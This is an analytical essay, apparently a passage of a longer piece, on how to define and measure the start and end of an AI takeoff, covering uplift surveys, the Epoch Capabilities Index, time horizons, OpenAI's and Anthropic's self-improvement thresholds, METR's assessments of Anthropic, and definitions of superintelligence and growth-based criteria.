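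Subtracting 1 from uplift greatly changes the measured growth rate. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling every two months, while uplift itself grew 3.2-fold, doubling about every four. The same answers also imply that time saved rose from 20% to 75%, which can't double again because it can't exceed 100%.

Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same factor. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole job gets done 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times as fast. Researchers may also still have to wait for the same chips. Some Anthropic staff guessed in October that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but METR, which was studying the company from inside, treated such guesses as very weak evidence.

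OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents multiply the team's output by about 1.7. This conversion is rough, because a team's output doesn't fall in exact proportion to its headcount. But the question is close to the definition of an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would give up all its software engineers to keep.

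None of this establishes a fixed ratio between uplift and benchmark scores. Davidson describes a loop in which a higher ECI increases research labour, which increases research effort, which raises the ECI again. He concludes that a moderate recent rise in the ECI brought a large increase in labour. Someone tracking only the ECI would have missed how much had changed inside the companies, though they might have expected far better models if they had tracked only labour.

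### The same progress on different scales

Naam mentions a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days and grow sevenfold in a year. This progress is a straight line on a chart of the ECI and an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons. Two people could therefore agree about every model and still disagree about whether AI progress is steady or explosive, because they are looking at different charts.

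Ord gives the older example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the rating system for chess players. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. The programs have improved exponentially by that measure.

Suppose an AI's ability A grows in proportion to itself, so dA/dt = kA, and define a second scale B = ln A. Then dB/dt = (1/A)(dA/dt) = k, so the same AI's ability grows exponentially on scale A and linearly on scale B. Whether growth is accelerating can also depend on the scale. If A = t², A rises by more each month, but ln A = 2 ln t rises by less each month.

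The time between two events does survive the change. A system reaches a given level at the same moment whether we write that level as A = 1,000 or ln A = 6.9. If f(A) is the rate of growth at level A, the time needed to get from A₀ to A₁ is

T = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to A₁,

and rewriting the integral in terms of B gives the same T. The condition is that the two scales always put systems in the same order. A takeoff claim that names its start and end levels therefore doesn't depend on the choice between A and ln A. A claim that AI will become "a hundred times more intelligent" in six weeks does. And if two measures rank systems differently, as coding skill and general ability can, they may give different durations even for someone who has both sets of measurements.

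Ord mainly asks whether growth could reach infinity in a finite time. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, then A = 1/(1 − t), and both A and its logarithm become infinite at t = 1. Any two scales that Ord calls "similar" also become infinite at the same time as each other, where "similar" means that if either one grows without limit, the other does too. He expects something to stop real growth before that point, such as a minimum time for one AI to build the next.

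The result fails when one scale has a ceiling. As a machine's error rate falls to zero, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, while its share of correct answers rises only to 100%. Ord thinks the time horizon is like the time between failures. METR's January note reports a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon. Even if it would, an infinite horizon wouldn't show that AGI had arrived, because a model that did METR's kinds of task perfectly at any length might still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas.

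Changing the definition can also make the horizon extremely large or even infinite. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* has a figure in its title equal to more than 800,000 years. The discussion there is about whether a model's success rate falls as slowly as people's does when tasks get longer. If it does, people may never overtake the model, in which case a horizon defined as the task length at which they overtake it has no finite value.

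### Years of progress

A forecast of "six weeks" is incomplete without the amount of progress expected in that time. Forecasters often express this amount in years of progress, where one year of progress is the improvement made in a year at a stated reference pace. Dividing the years of progress by the calendar time they take gives a speed-up factor. One year of progress in six weeks is a speed-up of 365/42, or about 8.7, and ten years in six weeks is about 87. These are averages, so the pace could be much slower in the first week and much faster in the last.

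Anthropic uses the unit for one of its safety thresholds. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the unit to technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they argue that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade. Ord considers a tenfold speed-up in AI progress itself, which he writes as replacing A(t) with A(10t). The curve keeps its shape and never heads for infinity, but society gets a decade of AI progress every year, which he thinks could be dangerous enough.

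Measuring progress in years also avoids the problem with logarithms. If AI reaches in six weeks the level it would have reached in a year at the reference pace, that is a year of progress whether we use A or ln A.

They do depend on the reference period, because the pace itself has changed. Suppose the time horizon grows 17-fold in six weeks. METR's three doubling times give three different speed-ups:

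| Reference period | Doubling time | A 17-fold rise counts as | Speed-up over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 2.2 years of progress | 19 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.5 years of progress | 13 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1 year of progress | 8.7 |

The ECI has the same problem. A gain of 14 points in six weeks is 8.7 times the pace since September 2024, but about 20 times the earlier pace of 6 points a year.

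The previous year is the worst baseline for a speed-up, because the baseline changes as progress accelerates. If progress doubled in speed and stayed there, the speed-up would be 2 in the first year and 1 in the second. A fixed period is better, but it has to be typical. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the company's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Infobae notes METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. To measure what AI adds, a forecaster should also choose a period before AI was doing much of the research.

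Claims about many years of progress are harder to interpret. At 14 ECI points a year, ten years of progress would be 140 points, but the weakest model in Epoch's table, a small one from April 2023, scores 54, only about 108 points below Claude Fable 5. Nobody has yet seen ten years of progress at that pace, so "ten years in six weeks" compares one forecast with another. The forecast for the ten years assumes that budgets, chips and staff would have kept growing as they did in the reference period.

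### What to measure over a few weeks

The time horizon is the easiest quantity to explain, because even someone who has never heard of a benchmark can understand growth "from tasks of a week to tasks of a year". But someone has to prepare and time those tasks before the takeoff begins, and year-long tasks can't be timed quickly. METR says that evaluating one model usually takes at least a week or two. The horizon might also become infinite before AI is superhuman at anything outside the test. It therefore suits the early part of a takeoff better than the later part.

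For a public claim about one or two years of progress, the ECI is probably the best choice. Its anchors are released models, it covers many kinds of ability, and new models can be scored without anyone timing people first. However, it needs new models to score. Between December 2025 and June 2026, a new public record-holder appeared about every six and a half weeks, so a six-week takeoff might start and finish between two public readings. Scoring unreleased models could provide more frequent readings, if companies agreed to publish the results.

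Effective compute is more useful inside a company or a forecasting model than in a public bet. A company can't add many chips in six weeks, so a large increase would have to come almost entirely from better methods. Those methods don't improve an AI model until the company trains one with them. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasting model in August to take this into account, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. A claim about effective compute therefore has to specify whether the period ends when researchers (or AIs) discover the methods or when a model has been trained with them.

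Uplift could give the earliest warning, because companies can survey staff or study their work logs every week. It is also closest to the proposed cause of a fast takeoff, which is AI speeding up the development of better AI. But it measures help with the work rather than the results, and it gets harder to define as AI takes over. METR already struggled to find developers willing to work without AI, and once AI does all the research, there will be no human speed-up to measure.

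Someone could make the "six weeks" claim testable by using the ECI to measure years of progress. They could claim that AI will gain at least 14 ECI points in 42 days, which is one year of progress at the pace of September 2024 to June 2026. A claim of ten years of progress would need tests that can still distinguish between models 140 points higher on the scale, and somebody would have to write those tests before the six weeks began.

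## Choosing the start condition

The commenter's six weeks were supposed to start with AGI, but nobody in the thread knew how to date it. Forecasters and AI companies have since used four kinds of start: a level of general ability, a share of tasks that AI can do, a choice between AI and human staff, and a rate of progress. If the end stays fixed, moving the start 30 days earlier lengthens a six-week takeoff from 42 days to 72, but hardly matters for a forecast of twenty years.

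### Human-level ability

Bostrom's takeoff starts at human-level AI, and most casual arguments still start it there. To tell when AI has reached that level, we would need a fixed exam with a list of tasks, a group of people to compare the AI with, a pass mark and a cost limit. No such exam is generally accepted. Bostrom compares the AI with a representative adult, while forecasters who use TED-AI compare it with top experts.

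AI's abilities are also very uneven. It reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but more than a year later METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models had designed were useful. So people can argue for a late start by citing something AI still does badly, or for an early one by citing any of the many human abilities it has already matched.

A weak definition of AGI makes takeoff look slower. Suppose two forecasters both expect superintelligence on 1 January 2035. The first uses "AGI" for a system that does most office tasks about as well as an average employee, and expects it on 1 January 2027. The second uses it for a system that matches top experts at virtually everything, and expects it on 20 November 2034. The first predicts a takeoff of eight years and the second a takeoff of six weeks, though they may agree about what AI will be able to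 do on every day until 2035.

Forecasters seem to use different start conditions in practice. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on Planned Obsolescence, that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it. Their takeoffs therefore look longer than they would under a stricter definition.

A very strict definition of AGI makes the measured takeoff shorter. If AI has to match people at everything, the clock can't start until its weakest ability reaches human level, and by then its other abilities may be far beyond that. Such a system might count as superintelligent by most people's standards on the day it qualifies as AGI. The takeoff would be short mainly because most of the growth came before the clock started.

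Cotra prefers a start condition that describes the work AI can do. Her example starts the clock when AI can automate all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Listing the work also makes it possible to start the clock when AI can do only part of it.

### A share of tasks

Tom Davidson used a partial start in a 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His main measure of takeoff starts when AI could "readily automate" 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. He counted as cognitive any part of a job that people do with their brains or could in principle do remotely, so part of a plumber's work counts. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020.

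AI can readily automate a task if organisations would profit from rearranging their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run copies of the AI in place of everyone who does the task. The timeline can therefore start before any employer has replaced a worker with AI.

Davidson admitted that the 20% threshold was fairly arbitrary. He thought that a single success, such as self-driving vehicles, could meet a 5% threshold, and that by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it paid for labour, so automating a fifth of that labour would be worth roughly 0.2 × $50 trillion = $10 trillion a year. Estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, from which he inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of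 tasks.

Revenue is only a rough guide to Davidson's threshold, which depends on what businesses could adopt, not what they have adopted. The share of tasks AI can do is itself hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the economy's tasks, AI adds new ones, and whether AI can do a task often depends on how much someone will pay for the attempt. Two careful observers could easily arrive at 15% and 25% in the same month.

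Davidson estimated the time between the two endpoints by dividing the gap in effective compute by its yearly growth. He guessed that AI able to do all the tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do a fifth of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, crossing the gap would take 4 / 0.5 = 8 years. Allowing for AI's help with research and its effect on investment reduced this to about five years, and allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs brought the median to about three.

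He ran a second clock on AI research alone, from 20% to 100% of the tasks in developing AI software and hardware. He then adjusted the model's results for things it left out, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in deployment. These were roughly his personal probabilities:

| | Economy's cognitive tasks, 20% to 100% | AI research tasks, 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 25% | 10% |
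| Less than three years | 50% | 30% |
| Median | 3 years | 5 years |

The research clock runs longer because Davidson thought AI research might be much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. If so, AI reaches 20% of research tasks early, when people still do most of the research and progress is fairly slow. By the time it reaches 20% of the economy's tasks, it already does most AI research, and progress is much faster.

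Suppose AI can do 20% of research tasks in year 0 and all of them in year 5, and 20% of the economy's tasks in year 2½ and all of them in year 5½. Takeoff then takes five years measured by research tasks but three measured by the economy's tasks, because only the research measurement includes the slow early period.

Six weeks is about 0.115 years. Davidson gave a 3% chance to a takeoff of less than 0.1 years on the economy clock and the same chance to one of less than 0.3 years on the research clock. So he would have put the chance of "six weeks or less" slightly above 3% on the economy clock and below 3% on the research clock.

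These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson described his probabilities as "massively in flux" even then, and the research clock may already have started. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. If writing code accounts for at least a quarter of the value of AI research, Claude's coding alone would account for at least 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of that value. But people still decided what to build and whether it worked. Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people, so someone could reasonably deny that it had automated those tasks.

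### A choice between AI and staff

A preference test avoids the need to count tasks. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) by whether a company building AGI would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has a similar test, comparing AI alone with the world's best human researchers alone, but forecasters also describe it as AI that can fully automate AI research.

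A company choosing between its engineers and AI has to weigh speed, quality, cost and reliability together, so the forecaster doesn't need to weigh them separately. The drawback is that no company ever has to make this choice. Suppose a company's engineers and AI together produce 100 units of useful software a month. AI alone would produce 60, and the engineers alone would produce 50. The company has an AC, because 60 is more than 50, but it would lose 40 units a month if it dismissed the engineers. A sensible company would keep them, and nobody outside would notice that the start condition had been met. Layoffs are weak evidence too, since companies also lay people off when they run short of money.

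By the same arithmetic, an AI can meet one description of SAR without meeting the other. If AI alone produces 60 units of research and the world's best researchers alone produce 50, the AI passes the preference test. But if the two together produce 100, the people are still very useful, and research isn't fully automated until AI alone produces about as much as AI and people together. More than six weeks could easily pass between those two points, so anyone who starts a timeline at SAR has to specify which one they mean.

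Companies could look for evidence without dismissing anyone. The cheapest method is to ask staff. They could use the question OpenAI asked its researchers, which was how much headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40%, while an AC would require software engineers to answer 100%. A company could repeat the question every month. But nobody answering has tried making that trade, and people may not judge their own replacements fairly. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, considered a staff survey weak evidence that AI couldn't yet automate research. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

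The amount of code is weaker evidence still. According to Fortune, Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. But the extra code may be less valuable, and the figure doesn't measure what either the engineers or the AI could do alone. A sceptic can also cite Naam, who found slower progress in ordinary work at OpenAI than benchmarks implied.

A trial would be more convincing. The company could give similar projects to people without AI and to AI without people, then have independent engineers judge the results without knowing who produced them. The trial would probably have to last months, because people who are used to AI would work unusually badly in their first weeks without it. An outage or a company holiday is a free but much shorter version of this trial.

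### A rate of progress

AI companies have set rules for when AI starts to speed up its own development. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reached one of them, "High", if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024.

OpenAI defined two ways to reach "Critical". One was a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other was a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months.

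If a generation took four weeks instead of twenty, six weeks would bring as much progress as 30 weeks did at the 2024 pace. That is far less than most people mean by an intelligence explosion, so using this threshold as the start condition leaves plenty of room for a takeoff to follow. The requirement of several months is a bigger problem, because a six-week takeoff would be over before anyone could confirm that it had begun.

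The alternative condition, a "superhuman research-scientist", could give an earlier signal, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explained how such an agent would differ from systems that are already superhuman at narrow tasks. It adds that OpenAI used outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks when it released GPT-5.5, but none for self-improvement. OpenAI was therefore deciding for itself whether rules that might require it to slow down applied.

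A forecaster who borrows OpenAI's threshold should also quote its wording and date, because a later revision could change when the timeline starts. In August 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version. In November, OpenAI published new safeguards for research, internal use and release (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

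Anthropic's threshold has already changed in this way. In 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy had separate thresholds for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and AI that could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and referred instead to compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one. This could mean doubling the pace of AI improvement or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the pace of AI improvement.

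The policy changed three more times by July, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the two ways to meet the threshold as they stood in November. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, and it comes with several conditions:

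- Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would bring in two.
- The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

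A takeoff timeline could start at very different times depending on whether it uses Anthropic's doubling or OpenAI's factor of five. Suppose a company's pace of progress is 1 in month 0 and doubles every six months. It reaches 2 in month 6 and 5 in about month 14, so the two starts would be about eight months apart even if both companies used the same baseline.

### When did Anthropic cross its threshold?

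Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to date a start that is defined by a rate. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

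In a broader investigation published on the same day in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is too wide to show whether progress is well short of the threshold or long past it.

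The cause is uncertain too. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If we divide the extra 0.9 in proportion, AI contributed about 0.72, so the pace with AI's contribution alone would have been about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic's policy allows for other causes, since AI only has to account for a substantial part of a doubling, but a rule that counted only AI's contribution would give a later start.

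The people best placed to judge didn't agree on a date either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's Cotra as saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

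Anthropic's stock-market filings changed over the same few weeks. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 9 November it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably didn't meet the threshold. The next day it said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

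Someone who had predicted that superintelligence would arrive six weeks after Anthropic crossed its threshold could therefore choose among several dates:

| Possible start | Reason for choosing it | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | METR's measured period of faster progress begins | November or December 2025 |
| 15 July 2026 or earlier | METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold | 26 August 2026 or earlier |
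| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic announces that it has met the threshold | 22 December 2026 |
| Still to come | The future models that Anthropic expects have to arrive first | Unknown |

The prediction has already failed under either of the two earliest start conditions. Under the November one, it remains open until just before Christmas, and under the last one, nobody can score it yet. The gap between 15 July and 10 November is 118 days, almost three times the predicted six weeks.

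An expected acceleration is a poor start condition for timing a takeoff, because it might come a year later or never. It makes sense to count expectations in a safety policy, since benchmark scores describe existing models and a company that waits for a clear trend may act too late. Anthropic's filing doesn't name the future models or give the size of the acceleration the company expects from them, and the company kept METR from publishing its forecasts of how those models would perform.

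### Fixing the remaining details

A start condition should first specify whether it applies to one company or to the whole field. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

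The growth rate of an industry total can also rise when no company's growth rate does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the total would have grown faster even if each company's growth rate had stayed constant.

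Starting the timeline when the first company crosses the threshold avoids this problem, but it makes false alarms more likely. If five companies each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly appearing to cross, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. An outside evaluator should therefore check the first claim before anyone accepts it.

The next choice is whether to count unreleased models or only public ones. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a clock based on public releases would have missed them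 all.

Public models can still give the right duration if companies always release them after the same delay. The error comes from any change in the delay:

measured duration = true duration + (delay at the end − delay at the start)

If a company holds back the starting model for eight weeks and the final one for sixteen, a six-week takeoff appears to last fourteen weeks when judged by release dates. Companies might well hold back a much more powerful model for longer, so a six-week claim should use unreleased models for both its start and end conditions and rely on an evaluator with access to them.

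A forecaster also has to choose whether the start is the first time a measure crosses the threshold or requires it to stay there. One good test result may be luck, but the several months OpenAI requires are too long for a fast takeoff. A forecaster can combine the two by requiring the level to hold for a month, then dating the start from the first day of that month. People will then always learn of the official start after it has happened. That's fine for scoring a forecast, but a government that wants time to react needs a separate, earlier alarm, and Anthropic's use of expectations makes more sense for that.

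A preference test backed by a trial is probably the best start condition for a "six weeks" claim. Anthropic's doubling comes too early for a claim about human-level AI, and a share of the whole economy's tasks is too hard to measure. The six weeks could start on the day a leading company first uses a model that does a fixed set of research projects, without human researchers, at least as well as the company's researchers do them without AI. An outside evaluator should choose the projects and record the human results beforehand, while some people are still willing to work without AI.

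The trial could take longer than six weeks and the start date could still be found. If the company keeps copies of its models, the evaluator can test the older ones afterwards and find the first that passes. Suppose the last model to fail went into use on 24 February and the first to pass went into use on 10 March. The ability may have emerged in training at any time in those two weeks, but the clock starts on 10 March because the rule is based on first use.

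## Choosing the end condition

If the "six weeks" claim is right, a takeoff that starts on 10 March ends on 21 April. Somebody then has to judge whether the AI that exists on that date is what the forecaster predicted. Forecasters mostly choose among five end conditions, some of which are much easier to confirm than others.

| The clock stops at | Good for | When an observer could know |
|---|---|---|
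| TED-AI | Planning for the end of most paid thinking work | After months of trials in many jobs |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Testing claims about an intelligence explosion | Once evaluators agree on a scale and have hard enough tasks |
| A fixed amount of progress | Comparing the speed of different periods | Within weeks of testing the model |
| A jump in world output | Taxes, pensions and other economic policy | Months or years later |
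| The point of no return | Deciding how soon to act | Possibly never |

### Matching the top experts

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a thought experiment to make TED-AI's "virtually all cognitive tasks" testable. The AI enters the world of late 2025 with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It qualifies if it could then fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. There may not be enough chips to automate all of these jobs at once, so it only has to be able to automate any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

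The thought experiment puts a number on "virtually all", limits the cost, and keeps the target fixed as AI changes the job market. But nobody can send an AI back to 2025, and the three months of preparation are twice as long as the takeoff we want to time. At best, an evaluator could approximate the test afterwards by trying a saved copy of the model on a sample of jobs.

The test may also be easier to meet than the definition. A firm can automate its bookkeeping with an AI that matches an ordinary bookkeeper, even if the best bookkeepers are still better. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues described TED-AI both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks. AI could meet one description months before the other, so anyone claiming six weeks to TED-AI should quote one of them and use it throughout.

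### How far above the best humans?

A timeline may end at superintelligence (ASI), which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Chess is a good place to test this, because chess players have ratings. Suppose the median professional has a rating of 2400 and the best human 2850, a gap of 450 points. Doubling the gap in rating points gives

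2850 + 2 × 450 = 3750.

But ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win, so we can also express a player's strength as 10^(rating/400). If we set the median professional's strength at 1, then:

- the best human's strength is 10^(450/400) ≈ 13.3
- the gap between them is 13.3 − 1 = 12.3
- ASI's strength is 13.3 + 2 × 12.3 ≈ 38
- ASI's rating is 2400 + 400 × log₁₀(38) ≈ 3030

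Chess ratings of 3030 and 3750 can both be described as "twice the gap". The best human would score about 26 points in a hundred games against a machine rated 3030, which is a clear defeat, but hardly anyone would call that machine superintelligent. Against a machine rated 3750, the same person would score roughly half a point. If chess programs improved by 50 points a year, they would reach 3750 more than fourteen years after reaching 3030.

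So a definition of this kind doesn't specify a level until somebody chooses the scale, and that choice affects how long the takeoff lasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, used a similar gap to define a "superintelligent AI researcher" and said that they meant twice the difference in log space, which in chess means rating points. But they also described the gap in a way that doesn't match this, writing that the AI should be two doublings further above the top researcher than the top researcher is above the median. Doubling the odds takes about 120 rating points, so two extra doublings would put the threshold at 2850 + 450 + 241, or about 3540.

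The AI Futures Project's later model has a cleverer method. Imagine an endless supply of people from the process that produced the real ones, for instance on parallel Earths. Find the AI's percentile among them, then convert that percentile into standard deviations above the median, as if ability followed a bell curve. Writing s for the number of standard deviations, the condition is

s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median)].

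An ASI must be three times as many standard deviations above the median as the best human. A percentile is the same whether we use ratings or odds, because it depends only on rank. If chess ratings follow a bell curve among professionals, this method gives a threshold of 3750. If playing strength does instead, the threshold is 3030. Facts about people therefore determine the scale, which is much better than leaving it to the forecaster's taste.

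Nobody can look up the percentiles. If the best human is one in a thousand, that is 3.09 standard deviations, and an ASI has to be three times as far out, at 9.27. About one person in 10²⁰ would be that good. That is roughly a billion times the number of people who have ever lived, so the bell curve is pure extrapolation at that point. If no possible human could play as well as the AI, its percentile is 100%, which converts to infinitely many standard deviations, so it would qualify even if it were only slightly better than the best possible human.

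The "median professional" is also hypothetical. The model defines it as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, if they had all trained professionally for the task. This stops the threshold from depending on how selective each profession is. The choice also affects the result a lot. In rating points, the ASI threshold is 3 × best − 2 × median, so lowering the median from 2400 to 2200 raises the threshold from 3750 to 4150.

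A chess rating of 4150 may be impossible. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that ratings must level off near perfect play, because at some point there is nothing left to learn about the game. If perfect play were rated 3600, an unbeatable machine would still fail the 3750 test. Many ordinary tasks also have ceilings. If an accountant adds up a column of figures without mistakes, an AI can be far better only by being faster or cheaper. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 definition required the doubled gap at *every* cognitive task, so one such task would make the definition impossible to meet. The later wording, "virtually all", is better as long as someone lists the exceptions beforehand.

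### A fixed amount of progress

A forecaster can avoid having to decide what counts as superhuman by ending the timeline at a stated amount of progress, such as a score 14 points above the starting model's on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An evaluator could confirm that score soon after getting access to the new model.

The drawback is that we don't know how capable the progress would make AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long it would take to get from their superintelligent AI researcher to ASI if only humans did the research, with a fixed supply of computing hardware. Their median was 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million. Given that range, "ten years of progress in six weeks" might take AI well past superintelligence or leave it far short. The claim is a good way to specify speed, but it doesn't establish that superintelligence would arrive within the six weeks.

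The end condition could also be a number of AIs. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) suggests ending takeoff in the first year when the world could run ten billion AGIs, meaning AIs that can do virtually all cognitive tasks. He thinks their collective abilities would then significantly exceed humanity's. Observers could estimate the number from the stock of chips and the computation each AI needs. Davidson gives 10¹⁵ operations a second as a standard guess for a human brain and 10¹⁴ for an A100, a chip then common in data centres. If an AGI needs as much computation as a brain, each would need ten A100s, and ten billion would need a hundred billion. Nobody could build that many in six weeks, so a takeoff that short would have to rely on existing chips or on greatly reducing the computation each AI needs.

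### A jump in world output

Christiano's 2018 growth criterion, which Yudkowsky objected to in 2021, requires no judgement about intelligence. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. He also expected output to double over eight years before it first doubled within two. Output doubles in four years if it grows about 19% a year, and in one year if it grows 100%. The recent rate is about 3%, so the criterion separates an economy that spends years at intermediate growth rates from one that skips them.

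"Slow" is a slightly misleading word for it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers AI that can substitute perfectly for human workers and whose output triples every year. Here is that case with human output fixed at 100:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
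| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. By this criterion, the takeoff is therefore slow, although the economy looked nearly normal in year 1 and doubled within a year by year 5. On this simple model, the classification depends roughly on whether AI output more than triples each year. Another contributor to the same discussion expects takeoff to be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on how much value each measure assigns to AI research relative to other thinking work.

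Christiano's criterion also classifies takeoffs by their shape without measuring how long they take. If the world economy doubled over four years thanks to fairly good AI, and a company's best model then went from human level to superintelligence in only six weeks, the takeoff would still count as slow.

One of Davidson's two variants divides each doubling time by the next. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and 2 or less slow. In the historical data he used, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of 2 to 3, and none since has reached 2. AI Impacts looked for a fast jump and found a plausible one around the invention of farming, so fast growth by this measure may have a precedent.

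His other variant does give a duration. It runs from when AI pushes world growth to 5% a year until growth reaches 20%, by which time he expects people to be struggling to keep up. Growth that only makes up for a war or a disaster doesn't count. The thresholds are arbitrary, as he says, but they give the takeoff a definite start and end.

### Kokotajlo's objection to GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that forecasters shouldn't define takeoff by economic growth, because he cares about when people lose the ability to prevent a catastrophe. More capable AI could cause both that loss and faster economic growth, but the two effects may need different abilities and follow after different delays, so anyone who expects them to coincide has to explain why.

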